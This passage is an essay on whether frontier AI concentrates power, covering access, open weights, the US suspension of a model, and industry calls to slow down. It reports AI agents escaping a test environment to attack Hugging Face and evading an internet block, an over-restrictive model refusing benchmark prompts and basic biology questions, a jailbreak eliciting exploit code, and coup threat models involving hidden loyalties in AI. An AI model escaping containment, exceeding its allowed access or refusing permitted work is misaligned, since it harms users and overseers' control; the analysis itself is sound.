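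The biggest limitation of Alexander's evidence here is that it is about extinction. The survey did mention "disempowerment", but only of humanity as a whole. A few people could use AI to dominate everyone else without humanity losing control of AI. Somebody could accept everything Alexander says and still think fears of concentrated power are overblown or self-serving. The early emails help a little, since they show that even before OpenAI existed, Altman was worried about Google winning the race. But he was thinking of starting a competitor, so he was hardly neutral.

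Better support for the warning comes from people who don't build frontier systems. Scott and Torres fear the companies' power and don't sell AI models themselves. The most detailed argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit. They note that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

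Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody could train hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. They recommend, among other things, that developers audit models for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another.

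The argument is a forecast and could be wrong, because it assumes that AI will become much more capable and that armed forces and governments will hand important work over to it. But it doesn't rely on trusting Altman, Amodei or Zuckerberg. Davidson and his co-authors list the heads of AI companies, along with heads of state and military officers, among the people who might attempt such a coup.

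## Whether giving people access to AI gives them power

OpenAI's defence depends on the idea that people gain power by using AI, even when somebody else owns the model. Critics such as Scott and Ng answer that users have only the power the owner allows them. To some extent they are talking about different things. A tenant who uses ChatGPT to fight an unlawful eviction gains power over her landlord but not over OpenAI.

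### Using, downloading and training a model

Suppose a hospital wants AI to summarise patients' records. It could pay to use a closed model through the developer's service, download and run an open-weight model, or train its own. The law applies in all three cases, but the arrangements otherwise differ a good deal.

| | Using a company's service | Running a downloaded model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
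| Who can switch it off? | The developer, its cloud partners, or a government that can give them orders | Whoever owns the chips it runs on | Whoever owns the chips it runs on |
| Who sets the rules? | The developer | The user, within the terms of the licence | The organisation that trained it |
| Who can change the price? | The developer | Chip suppliers and hosting companies, which compete with one another | Suppliers of chips, electricity and expertise |
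| Who keeps the profit? | The developer and its cloud partners collect a fee, and users keep what they earn with the model | Users and hosting companies, unless the licence gives the developer a share | The organisation that trained it |

With a service, the hospital can use the best model on the market without buying chips or hiring specialists. But it then depends on the developer's later decisions, and threatening to leave works only if another company sells a model about as good.

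A hospital that downloads a model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, change how it behaves and keep its records in the building. But it still needs chips, and if it rents them, their owner can cut it off. Small models can avoid this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants by pointing a phone at a leaf. The model runs on the phone and needs no signal, so nobody can cut off their access.

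Training a model gives the most control but costs by far the most. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. But Asawa and Gonzalez wrote in June 2026 that the data, talent and compute needed for frontier systems are increasingly out of reach, and that fewer and fewer people outside private laboratories understand how to make them. Downloading a model does little to change that because, as Scott complained, developers usually don't disclose how they made it. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the information about training data needed to make it fully open source.

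### Mythos and the case for withholding access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, was too dangerous to sell to the public. The model was so good with code that it could find security flaws in other people's software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

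The security argument for giving defenders a model first is about timing. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and get it onto people's computers. If everybody receives the model on the same day, attackers start with an advantage. Giving it to defenders first lets them start on fixes before attackers have the model. The software developer Simon Willison was persuaded, as he says in the title of Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

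Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Altman comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in usage credits and donating $4 million to open-source security groups.

Later evidence supports the argument about timing. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. So defenders do need to move quickly. The test also shows that withholding a model only delays attackers, since by the autumn anyone could download one that could do this.

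Mythos makes it less clear that wide access always spreads power. People who have never heard of the model are safer if somebody used it to fix their browser. But Anthropic chose who counted as a defender, and a small software company outside the programme had to hope that one of the chosen organisations would check its code.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough for models of this class, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that anyone could buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was still only for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

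### How users lost Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, on terms it wrote alone. It charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Subscribers would get the model at no extra cost for only two weeks. Anthropic would store prompts and answers for 30 days, or up to two years if it suspected a breach of its rules. Filters would pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

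Even very large customers had little say. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft used other Claude models under an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing, but restricted internal use of Fable 5 because of the new rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. It did so every time on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

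Customers did have some influence. Anthropic apologised for secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to AI researchers, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It stored data to detect people trying to get around the safeguards, but by September it was offering businesses an alternative that it said was just as protective.

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

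The letter required Anthropic to cut off only foreigners. Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too, though it had little practical choice, because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality. The order affected Americans only because Anthropic ran the model from a central service that couldn't distinguish them from foreigners.

Axios and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the order, though they could both be true. Axios reported that the White House had flagged a vulnerability and that Anthropic triggered the controls by disputing how serious it was. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

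Anthropic later tested the jailbreak and found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the government took Fable 5 away from its users over something those users could have done with several rival models.

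On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

They got it back on different terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and compute for testing them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from Ng's company, reports that some users complained the model now refused basic biology questions. The account discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's board. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its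 new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Anthropic set the original terms, the government decided who could keep using the model, and the two negotiated its return. Customers took no part in these decisions. They could still use Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models, and few people can have come to depend on a model that was three days old. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for years would do far more damage. The June order would not have affected a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines.

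Anthropic did not object to the government having this kind of power. It wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Ng's company questioned whether governments should intervene at all, but agreed that any process should be predictable. Open-weight models are the obvious first option for the countries that Ng expected to seek alternatives.

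### Does the licence matter if somebody else owns the chips?

Amodei doubts that open weights would free people from dependence. On 15 August 2026 he answered Gavin Baker's case for distributing AI widely. Amodei wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", because of what he called the extreme implications of the scaling laws. These are the regular improvements that developers get from training models with more compute and data. He put the argument in a few sentences, but it seems to go like this:

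1. More compute makes better models.
2. Whoever has the most chips can therefore train the best models, and can also run the most copies of any model.
3. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the model, but it gives nobody any chips.
4. Open weights therefore move power from the developer to the owners of the chips, who are roughly the same few companies, plus perhaps the hardware makers.

The argument is awkward for Anthropic as well as for its critics. If compute is what concentrates power, Anthropic adds to the problem whenever it buys more, whether or not it publishes its models. Amodei answers that regulation can address this in ways that licences can't. He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below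 a $500 million threshold, so its burden falls on the leading companies rather than their challengers.

Baker and Yann LeCun had both argued for spreading models before Amodei wrote this, but neither had addressed the chips needed to run them. LeCun drew a comparison with the printing press, but anyone who can read can use a printed book, while a large model is useless to people who can't run it.

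LeCun could fairly answer that knowledge also reduces the number of chips people need. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, published in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to an analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This weakens the first step of Amodei's argument but doesn't refute it. A cheaper method helps a small laboratory catch up, but if the method is public, a company with a hundred times as many chips can use it too.

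A better objection is that Amodei's fourth step makes the shift sound less important than it is. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers in July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. This supports Amodei, since having an excellent model wasn't enough without the chips to run it. But Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, which would let any company with spare chips offer the same model. A customer who disliked one host's prices or rules could then move to another without changing models. Fable 5's customers had no such choice in June, because every cloud company that offered the model depended on Anthropic.

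Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He seems to think that publishing weights would change a great deal, not just move power around among the same few companies.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts the scaling laws as fully as Amodei does but doesn't think they determine who will have power. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he recalled the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to free computing from the big mainframe companies. They succeeded because computers became small and cheap, whereas frontier AI is moving into ever larger data centres. Barak therefore worries that concentration could be the "default path". But he argues that compute determines only how capable AI becomes, and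 that people, institutions and legislators can still choose who governs it and who benefits from it.

Barak and Amodei both rely on institutions to keep scaling laws from determining everything. Barak is warier of restricting access in the name of safety. He cites McCarthyism and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed as cases where governments responded to a genuine threat by taking away too much freedom. He also thinks developers have to design for the spread of power from the start, because otherwise people may never reach "a decentralized future via centralized means". He wrote the essay after a discussion with Altman and stressed that the views were his own. Those views are in tension with OpenAI's plan to build enormous data centres now and spread the benefits through them.

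### What the figures show

The gap between open and closed models is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a publicly available closed model first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days before that date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This is good evidence that capability spreads, since anyone with the hardware can now run a model about as good as the best product on sale in early September.

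It is weaker evidence that the leaders are losing their lead. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag has gone up and down without disappearing. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. Because of the difference between the Chinese and American models, a ban on Chinese weights would set American users of open models back by about three months.

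In cybersecurity, open models are further behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier for Epoch AI and found it six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested earlier models using a different method, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again. They do suggest that the leading companies keep their advantage for longer in one of the fields where AI is most dangerous. That leaves more power with those companies, but it also gives defenders time to fix their software.

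Prices mostly suggest that access is widening. In April, Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Two months later it was selling the more capable Fable 5 to the public for less than half as much. In September it made a 75% cut to the price of reusing material that the model has already processed. Mozilla found that month that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a widely used index. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

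But these figures show how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper, and the newest level is still expensive. Fable 5.1's base price in September was the same as Fable 5's in June. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Last year's model may be enough for a tenant who only needs to understand her lease, but it may not be enough if she is in court against a company that uses this month's model.

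The clearest evidence of concentration is in the figures on compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They also found that new capacity is doubling every nine months. More capacity should make AI cheaper for everyone, as OpenAI argues, but it doesn't change anybody's share if it keeps going to the same places.

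Those percentages measure where the chips are, not who owns them, and many owners rent their chips to anyone who pays. But location determines which government can give the orders. A company in Brazil that runs an open-weight model on rented chips in Virginia is independent of the model's developer but still exposed to the US government's decisions. Ownership is limited too, because few companies can spend anything like Meta's budget for 2026, and downloading a free model doesn't give anyone a share of the chips Meta buys.

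### Which kinds of power access spreads

Altman is right that access to AI gives people more power in dealing with landlords, insurers and large companies. Critics who call access worthless overlook how much it matters to people who could never afford professional help.

The advantage shrinks when the other side has AI too. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Jeremy Daly warns that if every litigant had a tireless AI lawyer, they might file endless motions and make the fight more expensive, with the same winners. The advantage also depends on how much AI each side can afford, because Meta's planned auction would give extra compute to whoever pays most. Daly objects that Zuckerberg, in his essay, uses "access" to mean both a free assistant that plans weekend recipes and enough computing power for a company to discover drugs, and so avoids the question of who gets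 enough to matter.

Users of a service gain much less power over the company that provides it. Daly was right to say of Meta's plans that "giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." But users can complain, as AI researchers did in June, and they can leave. Both work better when several companies offer similar models, so competition protects users more than any one company's generosity does.

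Open weights give people more power than access alone, because they also transfer some control. Other companies can host an open model more cheaply and nobody can withdraw it, which also makes publishing a dangerous one so risky. But people gain control only over models that already exist, and the owners of the largest data centres can do more with any model than its other users.

Neither arrangement gives the public a say in what the companies build next, how fast they build it, or how they use a system before anyone else knows it exists. Altman and Pachocki hoped that people everywhere would "build, benefit, and hold power". Selling access helps people build and benefit, within limits the seller sets. To hold power over frontier AI itself, people would need something that buying access doesn't give them, such as a law that binds the developer, a publicly owned data centre or a vote.

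## Whether frontier AI would be built anyway

AI companies tell people who want a say in what gets built next that somebody would build it whatever any one company did, so a responsible developer does more good by joining in than by staying out. This counterfactual defence fails if joining in makes the race to build AI worse. Anthropic relies on the defence most openly, but Altman used it before OpenAI existed, when he told Musk that since nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first.

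### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research along much faster.

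Williams thought George would probably be right to refuse the job, even though he should obviously take it if only results count. He believed each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and he objected to the idea that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent. If we were, George would have to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody worse was waiting to take his place.

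Even if George should take the job, he would still be making weapons, and he couldn't pass the responsibility for them to the man he kept out. Similarly, if Claude helped somebody commit an atrocity, Anthropic would have supplied the tool, even if a rival's model would have been more dangerous. The counterfactual defence might show that Anthropic made the best choice available, but Anthropic would still have to answer for what it built.

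Two years later Jonathan Glover asked whether the excuse works even for people who care mainly about results. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as they did after the first raid.

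Glover's example is a reply to people who think their own contribution is too small to matter. It doesn't address George's case, in which refusing would bring in someone worse. Glover was more willing than Williams to accept "someone else will do it" as a reason when it is true, but he warned that people often use it without checking the side effects, such as how their choice influences what others do.

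AI companies are more like the bandits than like George. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the other chemist out by filling it. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, it carried on, and the race gained a competitor. George is more like a safety-minded researcher who stays at a frontier company, despite Bengio's call to leave, because a less careful person would otherwise get the job.

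### When joining reduces harm

The defence can be written as a condition. Joining the race reduces harm only if:

p × (harm under the other leader − harm under you) > harm added by extra competition

Here "you" are the company deciding whether to join, and p is the chance that joining changes who leads. The left side is the expected benefit of having a more careful leader. The right side is the harm from extra competition, for instance if it leads every company to test its models less thoroughly.

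The figures below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Mild extra competition | Fierce extra competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that joining changes who leads | 10% | 10% |
| Harm under the other leader | 100 | 100 |
| Harm under you | 60 | 60 |
| Expected benefit of joining | 10% × 40 = 4 | 10% × 40 = 4 |
| Harm added by extra competition | 2 | 6 |
| Result | Joining reduces harm by 2 | Joining increases harm by 2 |

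The two columns differ only in the harm from extra competition, but that difference determines whether joining reduces or increases expected harm. In this example, the new company is much safer than its rival, but that helps only in the one case in ten where it ends up leading, while the extra competition causes harm in all ten. Joining therefore increases expected harm if competition adds more than 4 units, which is only 4% of the harm expected under the other leader.

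Nobody can measure these quantities, and each company judges its own safety. OpenAI's founders trusted themselves more than they trusted Google, and Anthropic's founders trusted themselves more than they trusted OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever have since started their own laboratories, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. These companies can't all be the most careful, and one that overestimates its own virtue will conclude that the condition favours joining even when it doesn't.

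More competition can also be beneficial, depending on what people fear. Another competitor makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but more likely that somebody will cause an accident by rushing. When OpenAI's founders worried about Hassabis becoming a dictator, a second laboratory was a reasonable remedy in itself. Anthropic's founders were more worried about safety, so for them adding a competitor was a harm that their own good conduct had to outweigh.

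### Is anyone able to stop it?

In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

He is probably right about any single company today. Axios counted four big laboratories in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and the lead has passed from one company to another. OpenAI set off the boom with ChatGPT, but Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was now winning. If Anthropic had closed in September, its customers could have gone to other suppliers. The best Chinese open-weight models are also only about three months behind the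 best products on sale.

That small gap is weaker evidence about what would happen if all the leaders slowed down. Chinese developers can learn from American research, and Amodei himself complains that they train models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. If so, some of their speed comes from the American companies, and they would probably slow down somewhat if those companies did.

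It also matters when somebody else would build the technology. "Someone will build it eventually" is much easier to defend than "someone will build it just as soon", but only the second claim shows that a new competitor does no harm by speeding things up. Amodei now puts a high value on time, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

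Karpf, who has spent years analysing manifestos by technology executives, rejects inevitability altogether. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change what makes money. His argument is a reason to think that people's decisions keep the race going, including the decisions of those who call it inevitable. It doesn't show that governments will regulate AI well, or that China's government would cooperate.

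### Did each new laboratory speed up the others?

The industry's history complicates the defence that frontier AI would be built anyway, because two groups responding to a danger each created another competitor. Altman and Musk started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough.

Critics say OpenAI spurred its rivals to build frontier AI. According to *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Google had invented the transformer but was slow to invest heavily in large language models. When OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 in 2020, DeepMind put more resources into such models, and Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them two years later. Meta's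 executives also hesitated until then. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague project before ChatGPT showed that it could make money.

Hao's account suggests that the big spending was not inevitable, at least not when it happened. But it can't show how long Google would have waited without OpenAI. Google had the researchers, the chips and the basic design, and some senior people there already wanted to go further.

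Some critics within the AI safety movement go on to argue that Anthropic's founders acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who sped up AI while offering safety as the reason. Their case rests mainly on what the founders did at OpenAI:

- Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019 he argued that OpenAI should make its language model bigger as fast as possible but hold back its release, so that OpenAI would have a lead it could use for safety work.
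- He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues preferred to grow more gradually.
- In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic were among the authors of a paper on scaling laws, which showed competitors how reliably bigger models improved.
- He and another future founder had also helped develop a way of training AI on human feedback. They presented it as safety research, but it later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

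The critics add that the founders then started a company that competed with OpenAI on capability as well as safety. Some critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but they are crediting Amodei's group with work that many others wanted to do. Sutskever was just as committed to making models bigger, and Altman and Brockman supported this. If Amodei had refused to work on GPT-3, OpenAI might well have built something like it anyway, perhaps a little later.

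The best reply to this charge is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build their models, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer by publishing its methods and competing for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, a process he calls a "race to the top".

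If he is right, the condition above omits a benefit of Anthropic's joining. It counts only the benefit of changing who leads, but a company that never leads could still reduce the harm its rivals do. In the example with fierce competition, Anthropic would need to make the other leader only slightly safer to reverse the result again. If its influence cut the harm under that leader from 100 to 95, and the rival still led in nine cases out of ten, expected harm would fall by 4.5 units, more than the 2 by which joining made things worse. The expected benefit of replacing the rival would shrink by half a unit, because the rival would be less harmful, but joining would still be better than staying out.

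Amodei acknowledges that this influence has a downside. "There is a real tension here," he wrote, because the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." A company therefore can't raise its chance of leading and assume that the harm from competition will stay the same. He also said Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The delay to the first Claude model is one example. But Anthropic was still winning the race, in Karpf's judgement, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its sacrifices, though real, evidently weren't large enough to take it out of the lead for long.

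Amodei gives another reply in his September essay. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling more capable ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. On this view, the time that everyone may have lost in the early years because of OpenAI and Anthropic was less useful than the same amount of time would be now.

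That is plausible for laboratory research, but other people could have used those years too. Legislators need time to pass laws and hire experts, and they can start before a dangerous model exists. A faster race also attracts money and competitors that will still be there later, when time is more valuable. Amodei can reasonably say that he didn't waste much research time, but he has a weaker answer for the time lost by the institutions he now wants to restrain the companies.

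### The July letter and the problem of going first

By summer 2026, many people inside the companies were saying that they would slow down if everybody did. In June, five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July and had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

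The letter says AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore wanted the US government to help develop ways to control the pace.

The letter's signatories didn't offer to slow anything themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts this in the letter's favour, because it allowed people who disagree about how soon a slowdown will be necessary to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Soares, who wants a ban, thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but still played down the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman said OpenAI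 had helped shape its wording. A count that Mowshowitz reproduced suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first evening.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If AI companies really were in that position, a company's offer to slow down along with everyone else would be worthless, because it would gain the most by speeding up once its rivals had slowed.

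The offer makes sense only if a company would rather slow down alongside its rivals than race past them. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player is willing to cooperate but afraid of being the only one, so the players most need a way to check on each other. A company might well prefer to slow down together if it thought that winning the race could mean losing control of its own AI. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

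### Amodei's offers in September and November

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and said the slowdown should begin. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

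Both are reasons to want a slowdown more urgently, but they don't make one easier to achieve, and in January he had said that slowing AI substantially was untenable. Even then he left some room for a slowdown, writing that controls on chip exports could give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. Still, if a slowdown among the leading companies is worth attempting now, he somewhat overstated how unstoppable the race was.

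His plan has three steps. The companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Only the other two steps would directly slow anyone down, and both depend on cooperation.

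The evaluators are still useful because, in an assurance game, the companies most need a reliable way to see what the others are doing. Anthropic offered one without waiting for a deal. The offer requires it to give up some secrecy but doesn't slow it down much.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", though Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. In July, OpenAI had said only that the world might need to slow down at some point.

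The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Amodei didn't ask for that, but he did write that companies could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage. If every company slows by the same amount, the leaders keep their lead. A slowdown could therefore make an accident less likely while also protecting the few leading companies. That protection is hard to reconcile with spreading power unless outsiders have a say in the terms.

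Companies may also be unable to make such a deal on their own. After Anthropic raised the idea in June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together, and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

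In November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. He still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise applies whatever rivals do, but it depends on the judgement of people with a great deal to lose from stopping. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, had written two months earlier that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Outsiders can hold Amodei to his promise only if they know what evidence would convince him that nobody could build AI safely.

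### OpenAI slows down alone

OpenAI has already done part of what the July letter said competitive pressure discourages. After the attack on Hugging Face, it tightened security and paused some training of the models it planned to release next for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which models improve through trial and reward. On 19 August, Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI had also found signs that its coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

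The new security measures soon failed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and that OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

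These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, and survive. They are poor evidence that OpenAI would accept a long slowdown for everyone's benefit. It was repairing its systems after its agents had attacked other companies, and it had legal and commercial reasons to do so whatever anyone else did. Astra had been released by early September, and the pauses were too short and limited to test whether rivals would respond by slowing down or by trying to take the lead.

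### How to tell whether a conditional offer is sincere

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do can develop AI as fast as they do in the meantime without contradicting itself, just as a driver can campaign for a lower speed limit while keeping up with the traffic. But a company that had no intention of slowing down could make the same promise, and it would behave the same way until its rivals agreed.

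A sincere company would want to make its condition for slowing down easy to meet. It would say which rivals have to slow down, by how much, and who would check. If it kept adding conditions as the others came closer to agreeing, people could fairly conclude that it never wanted a deal. A sincere company would also ask governments for legal permission to coordinate, since every company can otherwise use antitrust law as a respectable excuse for doing nothing.

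It could also move first by making small sacrifices and inviting the others to match each one. Anthropic's evaluators are a step of this kind, though they require little sacrifice. Holding back a finished model for a fixed period, and extending the delay if rivals did the same, would be more convincing because the company would lose sales. Accepting terms that might make it lose the lead would be better still, because followers have little reason to trust a slowdown that the leader designed to keep everyone in their current places.

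OpenAI has already made a conditional offer that would meet this last test. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with a like-minded rival that gets close to AGI first. If OpenAI wants people to believe the offer, it could say whether Anthropic would qualify, and if not, why not.

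## Whether the companies' conduct matches their words

No rival has yet tested OpenAI's 2018 offer, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would honour it. But the companies have already made many decisions about votes, money and models that people can compare with their principles.

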